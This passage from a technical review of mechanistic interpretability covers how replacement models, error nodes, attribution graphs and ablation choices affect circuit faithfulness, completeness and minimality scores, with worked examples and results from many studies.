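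Full replacement compounds these errors further, because the attention heads also read from a residual stream that contains them. The heads may attend to the wrong tokens, and they copy errors from one token to others. Tsui and colleagues found that full replacement lowered performance substantially. The sequential scheme instead adds a correct vector at every layer. Tsui and colleagues used this scheme to compare circuits from the two kinds of transcoder, and the direct scheme to design proteins with CLT circuits.

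The original attention outputs can also carry information from latents outside the circuit to later layers, because the heads computed them from a residual stream that contained everything the original MLPs had added. A good sequential score therefore shows that the circuit is sufficient when combined with the original model's attention outputs, but not that it is sufficient alone.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how replacing all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with a CLT changes its predictions. Their largest CLT for this model had 10 million latents and an average normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. With the MLPs replaced, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts, so the reconstruction errors changed the top prediction on the other half. The test was hard because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but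 with less than 80% confidence.

### Error nodes and subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the model's original MLPs and attention heads, which still compute each activation from the ones before it. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M, and treated the latents and errors as variables inside the model. Since the latents and the error add up exactly to the activation, the model's output stays the same until the researcher ablates something.

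They tested this on subject-verb agreement. They got circuits of different sizes by varying how large an indirect effect a latent or an error needed to count as a node. To score a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured faithfulness on new sentences. A score of 0 corresponds to the model with everything ablated, and 1 to the full model. The scores cover only layer 2 onward, because earlier layers mostly handle particular words and the new sentences contained different ones.

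Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. When the researchers built circuits from neurons by the same method, they needed about 1,500 to explain half of it.

This comparison favours the latents, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. A neuron is a single number, but an error node is a vector that can carry any amount of uninterpreted information. They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and even the larger circuits could no longer reach its full performance. The difference makes sense, because an MLP's output is only one addition to the residual stream, which holds the sum of everything the network has computed so far. Much of the small circuits' success therefore depended on uninterpreted error nodes.

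The reverse test, in which the researchers ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, gives better evidence for the latents. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every SAE error left in place. Getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds of them. The errors evidently could not sustain the behaviour without those latents.

The 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted, for agreement across a relative clause, was much less complete, with a faithfulness of only 0.21. This seems to conflict with the finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance, but that finding is an average over four types of sentence, and agreement across a relative clause may need more nodes than the others.

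The 86-node circuit also includes error nodes. The researchers noticed that the errors generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better, and they suggested that this share could measure SAE quality.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once and save its activations. They then replace the MLPs with the CLT's latents and fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their saved values. At every token and layer, they add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's estimate. On that prompt, every activation and logit then matches the original exactly.

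Freezing the attention patterns fixes how much each position attends to each other position, but the heads still compute the information they move. The sequential scheme instead fixes the attention outputs. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) explains the difference for FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. With frozen patterns, a change to an early latent can affect another token through attention, but it cannot change which tokens the heads attend to. The model handles normalisation similarly. It recomputes the average that it subtracts, which is a linear operation, but keeps the original denominator.

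After this freezing, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's own activation function. The input to a latent $t$, before that function, is then a sum of separate contributions (leaving out constant terms):

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier latent $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all linear paths from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention. Embeddings and errors contribute to $t$ in the same way. In an attribution graph, these contributions are the edges, and the nodes are embeddings, active latents, errors and output logits. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any explanation that leads back to one stops there.

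In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Latents for each word activate latents that promote its first letter in the right position, and these lead to latents that promote "DAG" as a whole. Suppressing the latents for one of the words weakened the latents for its initial, as the graph predicted.

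The local replacement model matches the original model exactly because its error terms supply whatever the CLT gets wrong. This match is not evidence for the graph, since a CLT with random latents would also match exactly. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

#### Replacement and completeness scores

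Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1.

The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backward from the output ends at an embedding rather than an error node. At each node, the walk moves to one of the inputs with a probability equal to that input's rescaled edge, and it stops at an embedding or an error node because neither has inputs. The completeness score is the share of a node's direct input that comes from something other than an error, averaged over the graph with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output.

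| Transcoders (10 million latents in total) | Replacement | Completeness | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.7 |

In the cross-layer graphs, 39% of the weighted influence traces back to error nodes. The two kinds of transcoder have almost the same completeness score, but the cross-layer one has a much higher replacement score. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because shorter paths have fewer opportunities to meet an error node. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If each step avoids an error node with probability equal to the completeness score, a cross-layer path of 2.3 steps avoids all errors with probability $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$, and a per-layer path of 3.7 steps does so with probability $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both values are close to the measured replacement scores, so most of the cross-layer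 advantage seems to come from path length.

Whether shorter paths are an improvement depends on what the original model does. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven successive Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer graph reduces them to latents in layer 1, which makes it easier to read. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is less accurate even though it scores better.

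The unpruned graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output and count the removed nodes as errors. For another invented acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Their default setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter setting reduced it to 27 nodes, with a completeness of 0.58.

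#### Does the original model work the same way?

To test whether the local replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the activations of both and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation causes these discrepancies, since the original model's normalisation denominator would adjust to a change.

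The graphs did better at ranking effects. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second latent of ablating the first. Part of this agreement is automatic because, with attention frozen, fixed weights determine the direct effect of one latent on another, so an experiment is nearly certain to confirm it. Only effects that pass through other latents provide an informative test.

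Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attends where it does. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". A language model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to latents at option B, but not to anything that explains how the model identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts for which this makes their graphs "essentially useless".

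Error nodes can obscure just as much. When the researchers gave the model a request for malware disguised with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors. The graph contained latents related to refusing, but they could not trace what had activated those latents.

### A failed replication in GPT-2 small

On the forum LessWrong, David describes an attempt to explain ordinary predictions of GPT-2 small with the SAE method of Marks and colleagues. The project scored each latent by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, kept the highest-scoring latents at each stage of the network, and computed the edges between them. Some edges needed a correction because part of one latent's effect on another can pass through a third.

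David then checked whether the last latent before the output had an obvious connection to the predicted token, as it should if the circuit explains the prediction.

| Prompt | GPT-2 small's top prediction | What the top latent promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
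| Make America Great | "Again" (95%) | Capitalized transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello" (9%) | Computer code |

David counted the first and fourth prompts as successes, but even for these, the three strongest inputs to the top latent explained nothing. For each prompt, they were two latents of unclear meaning and one that promotes casual exclamations. Two of the three were the same for both prompts.

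Five prompts are a small sample, and the scoring was strict, since a latent for the surnames of people named Michael is at least close to "Jordan". The agreement study by Marks and colleagues used pairs of sentences that isolated grammatical number, whereas here each prompt was used alone, with the loss as the metric. A latent can then score highly for helping to produce any plausible English, which may be why the same uninformative latents appeared twice.

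David concluded that SAEs describe each place in the network too locally for anyone to link the descriptions into an explanation, and that cross-layer methods are probably necessary. As evidence, David cites Ameisen and colleagues, who successfully explained how Claude adds two-digit numbers. That work used a different model, different tasks and much larger dictionaries, so it does not show that the cross-layer design was responsible for the success. CLTs also do not succeed reliably. According to Shi and colleagues, the researchers who applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that they gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

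### How faithful are current replacement models?

Studies from 2026 report anything from poor to nearly perfect fidelity, largely because they measure different things. Some measure one component at a time. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses sparse replacements for both the attention layers and the MLPs of a chess model, which could eventually remove the need to freeze attention. Each replacement explains more than 60% of the variance in the original component's output, with lower values for attention in the middle layers. These figures do not measure how the errors combine when all the replacements run together.

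A better reconstruction of each layer does not guarantee a better replacement model either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, and trained a linear correction to the result. This reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. The same pattern held in other models. The comparison slightly favours the neurons, because the correction was trained to match the original predictions as well as the layer outputs. It still shows that part of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

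The replacement score gives a third ranking. At the sparsity levels researchers normally use, one family of published transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but another type did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski also note that the full set of neurons has a replacement score of 1. Because a graph with no errors may explain nothing, the score is informative only at a fixed level of sparsity.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* how much the rebuilt output depends on which parts of the model are left on. They split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into about 10,000 simple pieces in active use, and trained a function to estimate which pieces matter on a given input. With all the pieces on, the model's loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces that the function marked as relevant, about 205 per token,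 it was 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, and 2.72 after 82%.

They also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. At a given sparsity, their pieces damaged the predictions less than either kind of transcoder did. This clear advantage disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on matching objectives. The transcoders tended to do well under their training conditions and worse under others, so a transcoder trained for one replacement scheme may give a misleading score under another.

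*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, from a study of how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts about a user. The replacement models, built from per-layer transcoders, gave the same top token as the originals on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues reported 50%, but the tests are hardly comparable. The memory prompts end in a fixed format that narrows down the next token, and in one of the three tasks the model only has to choose among four commands. The test by Ameisen and colleagues left out every token that the original model predicted easily.

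The description of the test also leaves unclear whether the replacement models kept their error terms, which matters for one of the paper's main findings. Mao and colleagues detected no circuit for extracting or retrieving facts in the smallest model, and they cite its 98.7% agreement as proof that poor transcoders did not cause this result. That argument is good only if the error terms were absent. Otherwise, the agreement would be high even with poor transcoders, and the missing circuit could be in the error terms.

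## How recovery is scored against the original model

A circuit's score compares three values of the metric $m$ that defines the behaviour. The full model gives $m(M)$. Ablating everything outside the circuit gives $m(C)$, and ablating everything gives $m(\emptyset)$, the value for the empty circuit. In an invented example, $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, with $m(M) = 4.0$, $m(C) = 3.1$ and $m(\emptyset) = 1.0$.

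### Recovery and faithfulness

Plain recovery divides the circuit's score by the model's:

$$R(C) = \frac{m(C)}{m(M)} = \frac{3.1}{4.0} \approx 78\%.$$

Faithfulness, in the form that Marks and colleagues use, first subtracts what the empty circuit achieves:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)} = \frac{3.1 - 1.0}{4.0 - 1.0} = 70\%.$$

The two numbers differ because the model still favors the right answer with everything ablated. Recovery includes this baseline preference, so even an empty circuit would score 25%. The gap grows when the baseline is high. On a two-choice task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a circuit with 70% accuracy in a model with 90% accuracy has a recovery of 78% but a faithfulness of 50%. The 70% target that Tsui and colleagues set for their protein circuits is for recovery without baseline subtraction, so it could include some of the baseline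 performance.

The baseline can also be negative. If the ablated units take their values from a contrast prompt with the opposite answer, the empty circuit gives that opposite answer. With $m(M) = 3$, $m(\emptyset) = -3$ and $m(C) = 0$, recovery is zero. Faithfulness is 50%, which is a better description because $m(C)$ is halfway between the baseline and the full model's score.

### Completeness

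Completeness reverses the experiment: the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. Marks and colleagues score it as the faithfulness of the circuit's complement,

$$F(M \setminus C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

and here 0 is ideal. If ablating the circuit in the invented case left a logit difference of 1.6, the score would be 0.2.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) score recovery without the baseline. They trained a small language model that keeps only eight neurons active in each MLP layer, and gave it the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability when they zero all the other neurons, while 20% remains when they zero the 11 instead.

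A low score here is weaker evidence than the name "completeness" suggests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that it is easy to reduce performance without ablating the full circuit. A circuit that lacks half of the relevant units could therefore pass. Removing an equal number of random units at least shows whether the damage is specific to the circuit. Senthil Kumar (2026) ran this control in *Circuit Condensation*, on circuits made of edges between components. When the task was to complete the Mary-and-John sentence, removing the circuit's edges cut median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, about the level of guessing, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. The contrast was less clear for subject-verb agreement, where accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.22 without the circuit's edges and to 0.62 without the random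 ones.

Wang and colleagues had originally asked for more. Under their definition, the circuit and the full model must respond alike to every further knockout, so that for each subset $K$ of the circuit

$$\big|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

is small. The number of subsets is far too large to test, so they sampled some. The definition also has odd consequences, which Niels and Iván work out in a forum post with small invented networks. One of them has a backup node, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A circuit without the backup fails the test, because knocking out the primary node breaks the circuit but not the model. Passing therefore requires including every backup. In another network, node A does the whole task, while two further nodes always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. The circuit of A and the +1 node counts as incomplete, and deleting the +1 node makes it complete.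 The test detects any disagreement between circuit and model, whether the circuit has too few units or too many.

### KL divergence and agreement on the top answer

All these scores depend on a metric that usually involves one or two words. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over the vocabulary:

$$\text{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_{w} p_M(w)\, \ln \frac{p_M(w)}{p_C(w)}.$$

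Here $p_M(w)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token $w$, and $p_C(w)$ is the probability that the circuit gives to the same token. The sum is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit.

Suppose that after "The teacher" the full model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 spread over thousands of other words. A circuit gives "is" 0.4, "are" 0.05 and the other words 0.55. In both cases "is" is eight times as likely as "are", so the logit difference is the same and the circuit has a faithfulness of 1. But the circuit has lost much of the model's ability to predict that a verb form should come next. The KL divergence reflects this loss, and is about 0.45 if the probabilities of the other words all rise in the same proportion.

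Whether the loss matters depends on the research question. A researcher studying only how the model chooses between singular and plural can ignore it.

Agreement on the top answer is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model rank the same token first. It is easy to understand but coarse. In the example above, the two agree because "is" remains the most likely token. They would also agree if the circuit gave "is" only a slightly higher probability than the second most likely token, but a small change could then make them disagree.

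### Doing the task and imitating the model

A circuit can do the task well without behaving like the model. If $m$ measures the preference for the correct answer, recovery and faithfulness rise whenever the circuit gets better at the task. KL and top-answer agreement measure how closely the circuit reproduces the model's output, right or wrong. On a prompt the model gets wrong, a circuit that answers correctly has a higher $m$ and usually a higher KL as well.

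Mueller and colleagues found that studies use "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs the task and for how closely it imitates the original model. They consider both aims valid, but found that some studies mixed them by searching for components with any strong effect and then scoring how well the circuit did the task. Looking only for components that help performance makes sense when asking which parts support an ability. Explaining the model's full algorithm, which may include undesirable behaviour, requires imitation. This is why Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure an ablated model's loss against the original model's predictions instead of the correct labels.

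Senthil Kumar directly tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. The method repeatedly removes the least important edges from a language model and trains a small add-on to its weights so that the remaining edges reproduce the original output distribution. If the add-on were trained on the correct labels instead, it could relearn the task through whatever edges were left. On unseen examples, the resulting circuits chose the same answer as the original model in a median of 96.5% of cases, with a median KL divergence of 0.215.

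The next test was whether a circuit's output could predict which examples the original model would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the retrained circuits had a median score of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits with the same number of edges from the unmodified model. The retrained circuits did better in 10 of the 11 settings where a comparison was possible, all of them on agreement or on copying repeated tokens.

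These circuits belong to a model whose weights were changed by training it to imitate the original model's outputs, and matching outputs only loosely constrains the internal computation. Even so, the lower score of the unmodified circuits shows that a circuit from the original model can still predict that model's errors rather poorly.

### Scores above 1

Many models contain units that make the right answer less likely, such as the attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the preference for the correct name. Ablating them improves the score. Korznikov and colleagues note that their measure can therefore exceed 1 when the neurons outside the circuit suppress the right answer on balance.

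In the invented case, suppose that the full model's 4.0 consists of the baseline of 1.0, plus 5.0 from units that promote the answer, minus 2.0 from units that suppress it. A circuit containing all the promoting units and none of the suppressing ones scores

$$m(C) = 1.0 + 5.0 = 6.0, \qquad F(C) = \frac{6.0 - 1.0}{4.0 - 1.0} \approx 1.67.$$

Although this circuit does the task better than the model, it is a worse description of the model. The score is a ratio of effects, not the percentage of the behaviour that the circuit explains.

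By the same arithmetic, a circuit can score exactly 1 while omitting a large part of the mechanism. If it leaves out the suppressing units and also promoting units that contribute 2.0, the two omissions cancel and $m(C) = 4.0$. This is harder under KL, where the omissions have to cancel for every word in the vocabulary at once.

Faithfulness can be far above 1. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, circuits for the name task in Gemma-2 2B, a small open language model, had an average faithfulness of 3.20 across circuit sizes. The search had selected connections that favor the correct answer, so the ones that oppose it were switched off.

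### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal ablation

An ablated unit must still take some value, and that value affects the rest of the model. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion, the only kind that measures the unit's importance, removes information about the prompt that the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information. The new value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the intact units and produce activations unlike any in training.

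To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which sets unit $A$ to the constant that does the least harm on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; E_{x}\big[\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big) \big].$$

Here $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with unit $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this output is from the original output $M(x)$. Gradient descent finds the constant $a$, starting from the mean.

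No ablation that ignores the prompt can do less damage than replacing values with the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, so they can't do better. Resampling draws values at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the lowest of those losses.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the name task in GPT-2 small, first for single attention heads and MLPs and then for circuits:

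| Ablation | Value given to the unit | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median unit | How much lower the KL is with optimal ablation, circuits of 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | – |
| Mean | Average over the dataset | 33.0% | 62% |
| Resampled | Value on a random other prompt | 17.7% | 88% |
| Counterfactual | Value on a matched contrast prompt | 88.9% | 32% |

Setting a typical unit to zero does about nine times as much damage as setting it to the best constant. Neither value contains information about the particular prompt, so nearly all of the difference comes from spoofing. Counterfactual ablation comes close to optimal for single units because the contrast prompt shares most of its words with the original.

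The choice of ablation also affects how good existing circuits look. Under optimal ablation, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand looks close to the best possible for its size, since the best circuit from Li and Janson's search had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other ablations, automatic searches found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, arguing that the hand-made circuit rests on a thorough understanding of the mechanism. Their argument is reasonable but partly circular, because it assumes that the hand-made circuit is right. A constant fitted to the task can also supply whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so optimal ablation does not test that part of the behaviour.

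#### How far published scores move

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes of method, and some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Four of the changes moved the score in a consistent direction:

- Ablating the edges outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised it substantially.
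- Replacing mean values with resampled ones lowered it, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating at every token, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Averaging over more prompts to compute the mean values raised it.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so the version that ablates edges at specific positions fits their hypothesis best. Under that version, the circuit's median score was well over 100%.

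In one task, Pythia-2.8B must name which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing its values with ones resampled from another prompt gives 0%, because that prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model outputs that sport. The same circuit therefore has a much lower accuracy under resampling than under mean ablation.

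Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on a program compiled into a tiny transformer, where the true computation is known. The program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. Zeroing that connection destroys the position, so the circuit must include the connection, but resampling replaces the position with an identical copy, so the circuit can omit it. Earlier work used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and three search methods based on resampling looked imperfect against it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of these methods to score edges, as the third already did, and none of the three made a mistake when compared with the resampling circuit.

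Similarly, in the name task, a circuit scored with zero ablation has to account for both the model's outputting a name and which name it outputs. Mean ablation preserves the model's tendency to output a name, so the circuit only has to account for which one.

#### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

If a search returns edges, the researcher can test only those edges or keep every outgoing edge of those edges' source nodes. The second option is more lenient, since one selected edge can add dozens of others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options on circuits that copy a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. Keeping all outgoing edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

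In tests by Miller and colleagues, the stricter edge-level ablation gave the higher score. The two results are compatible because the measures differ. Extra edges can carry signals that lower the logit difference as well as signals that raise it, and removing the ones that lower it can push the logit difference above the original model's value.

### Failures that averages hide

Researchers usually report one score for a whole dataset. They can average the logit differences first and then divide, as Wang and colleagues did, or compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. The first method gives $1.75 / 2.05 \approx 85\%$. The second gives 288%, the average of 75% and 500%. Prompts on which the model's logit difference is close to zero dominate the second method, because that difference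 is the denominator.

Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the circuit in GPT-2 small, and that a few prompts had recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. Although the circuit matches the model on average, it doesn't match it on many individual prompts. Circuits for completing Python documentation showed a similar spread.

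When recovery or faithfulness is averaged over prompts, errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit that scores 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the other half averages a perfect 100%. KL values can't cancel because they are never negative, but a low average can still include a few prompts with very high values.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) therefore looks for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. It found that a circuit can lose its explanatory power after small changes to the input, and it recommends building worst-case scores into the search itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which the GPT-2 name circuit failed systematically even on harmless inputs. The worst cases matter more than the average for a circuit meant to support a safety claim, because they are where the explanation would mislead someone relying on it.

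### Scoring methods across circuit sizes

A score for one circuit also depends on how large the researcher allowed it to be. Two methods are hard to compare if one reports 80% faithfulness with 100 edges and the other 90% with 300. Mueller and colleagues designed the circuit track of their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to remove this choice. It fixes the models, tasks, contrast prompts and ablation (counterfactual), and measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds with a proportion $k$ of the edges, two areas summarise the results:

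$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - F(C_k)\big|\, dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from matching the model, and 0 is best. Circuits with a faithfulness of 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.5.

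To build circuits for CPR, the benchmark takes the edges with the highest positive scores. For CMD it takes the largest scores of either sign, so suppressing edges can enter the circuit. These are some of its results on the name task:

| Method of scoring edges | GPT-2 small: CMD | GPT-2 small: CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
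| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Gradient estimate (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The learned mask is trained to keep the circuit's output close to the model's, as measured by KL divergence, so the circuit's CPR stays near 1, while the other two methods find circuits that outperform the model.

Patching each edge separately measures that edge's effect exactly, but on Qwen it does far worse than a gradient estimate of the same effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because patching is slow, so they used fewer examples for it, and because effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. They also trained a small model to implement a known circuit, which let them check the selected edges directly. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking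 of the edges, separate patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores, and the best gradient method scored 0.81.

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across all tasks, and several other gradient and mask methods came close. Results were worse on harder tasks. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best CMD was 0.01 on the name task but 0.18 on difficult school science questions. Scoring edges by the gradient method with mean or optimal ablation also gave poor results, with a CMD of about 0.30 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.03 for counterfactual ablation. Part of that gap arises because the test itself uses counterfactual values. Mueller and colleagues also learned the optimal constants separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson learn the two together.

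*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes CMD because a method that correctly identifies strong suppressing components will include them in its circuits, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. The objection is fair for small circuits, which may include the suppressing components before they include enough of the promoting ones. It is weaker for larger circuits, because a circuit needs both to imitate the original model completely. CMD is still used, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to compare attribution methods on Llama 3.1.

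*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the edge scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask, which raised CPR on GPT-2 small's name task to 2.43. The team's paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), also reports the best overall CMD, though its entries covered only the two smallest models. A second team recomputed the gradient scores on resampled training data and discarded edges whose effect changed sign. This lowered CMD on GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.02, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama the same approach scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of a plain gradient method. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its method also scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small, but 0.57 on Qwen, which is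 not far from random.

The areas give little weight to small circuits, so the many values near zero do not show that the benchmark is almost solved for easy tasks. Both integrals run over the proportion of edges on a linear scale, so circuits with 20% or more of the edges account for 80% of the range. Circuits made of random edges do nothing useful until they contain most of the model, yet they get a CPR of about 0.25 because the final interval runs from half of the edges to the full model. A method whose circuits fail completely up to 1% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 2% onward would have a CMD of about 0.015. Two methods with almost the same CMD can therefore differ greatly in the size of the smallest circuit that works, even though Mueller and colleagues intended the areas to capture faithfulness and minimality together.

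## What "minimal" can mean

Whether a circuit is minimal depends on the metric used to score it, the threshold for a good enough score, and the unit (a head, a neuron, a latent or an edge) that a researcher can remove to make it smaller. The protein circuits of Tsui and colleagues, for example, would probably be larger if the search had aimed for 90% of the probe's original score instead of 70%.

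*MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, uses "minimality" more loosely to mean the number of edges a circuit keeps. This count is convenient for comparing search methods at equal faithfulness, but it doesn't show whether a particular circuit could be smaller.

### Four grades of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four grades of minimality. All four use a pass-or-fail criterion for circuits, such as a KL divergence below some limit. The grades differ in which smaller circuits must fail that criterion.

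They illustrate the grades with a network that uses the exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕). The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so the XOR of a bit with itself is always 0. The network has two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The output is the XOR of all six nodes. This equals $x_2$, because $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$. A circuit passes if the XOR of its nodes equals $x_2$ for every input. Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 pass.

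| Grade | Condition on a circuit that passes | Example | Sets that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular unit makes it fail | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit makes it fail | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units makes it fail | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer units passes | $\{v_1\}$ | 1 |

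Every circuit that meets one of these conditions also meets the weaker ones above it.

The pair $\{v_2, v_4\}$ passes because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. Neither node passes alone, so the pair is subset-minimal but twice the size of $\{v_1\}$. A researcher who found only the pair would conclude that the network recovers $x_2$ by combining two other signals. But in the intact network, the contributions of both nodes cancel out.

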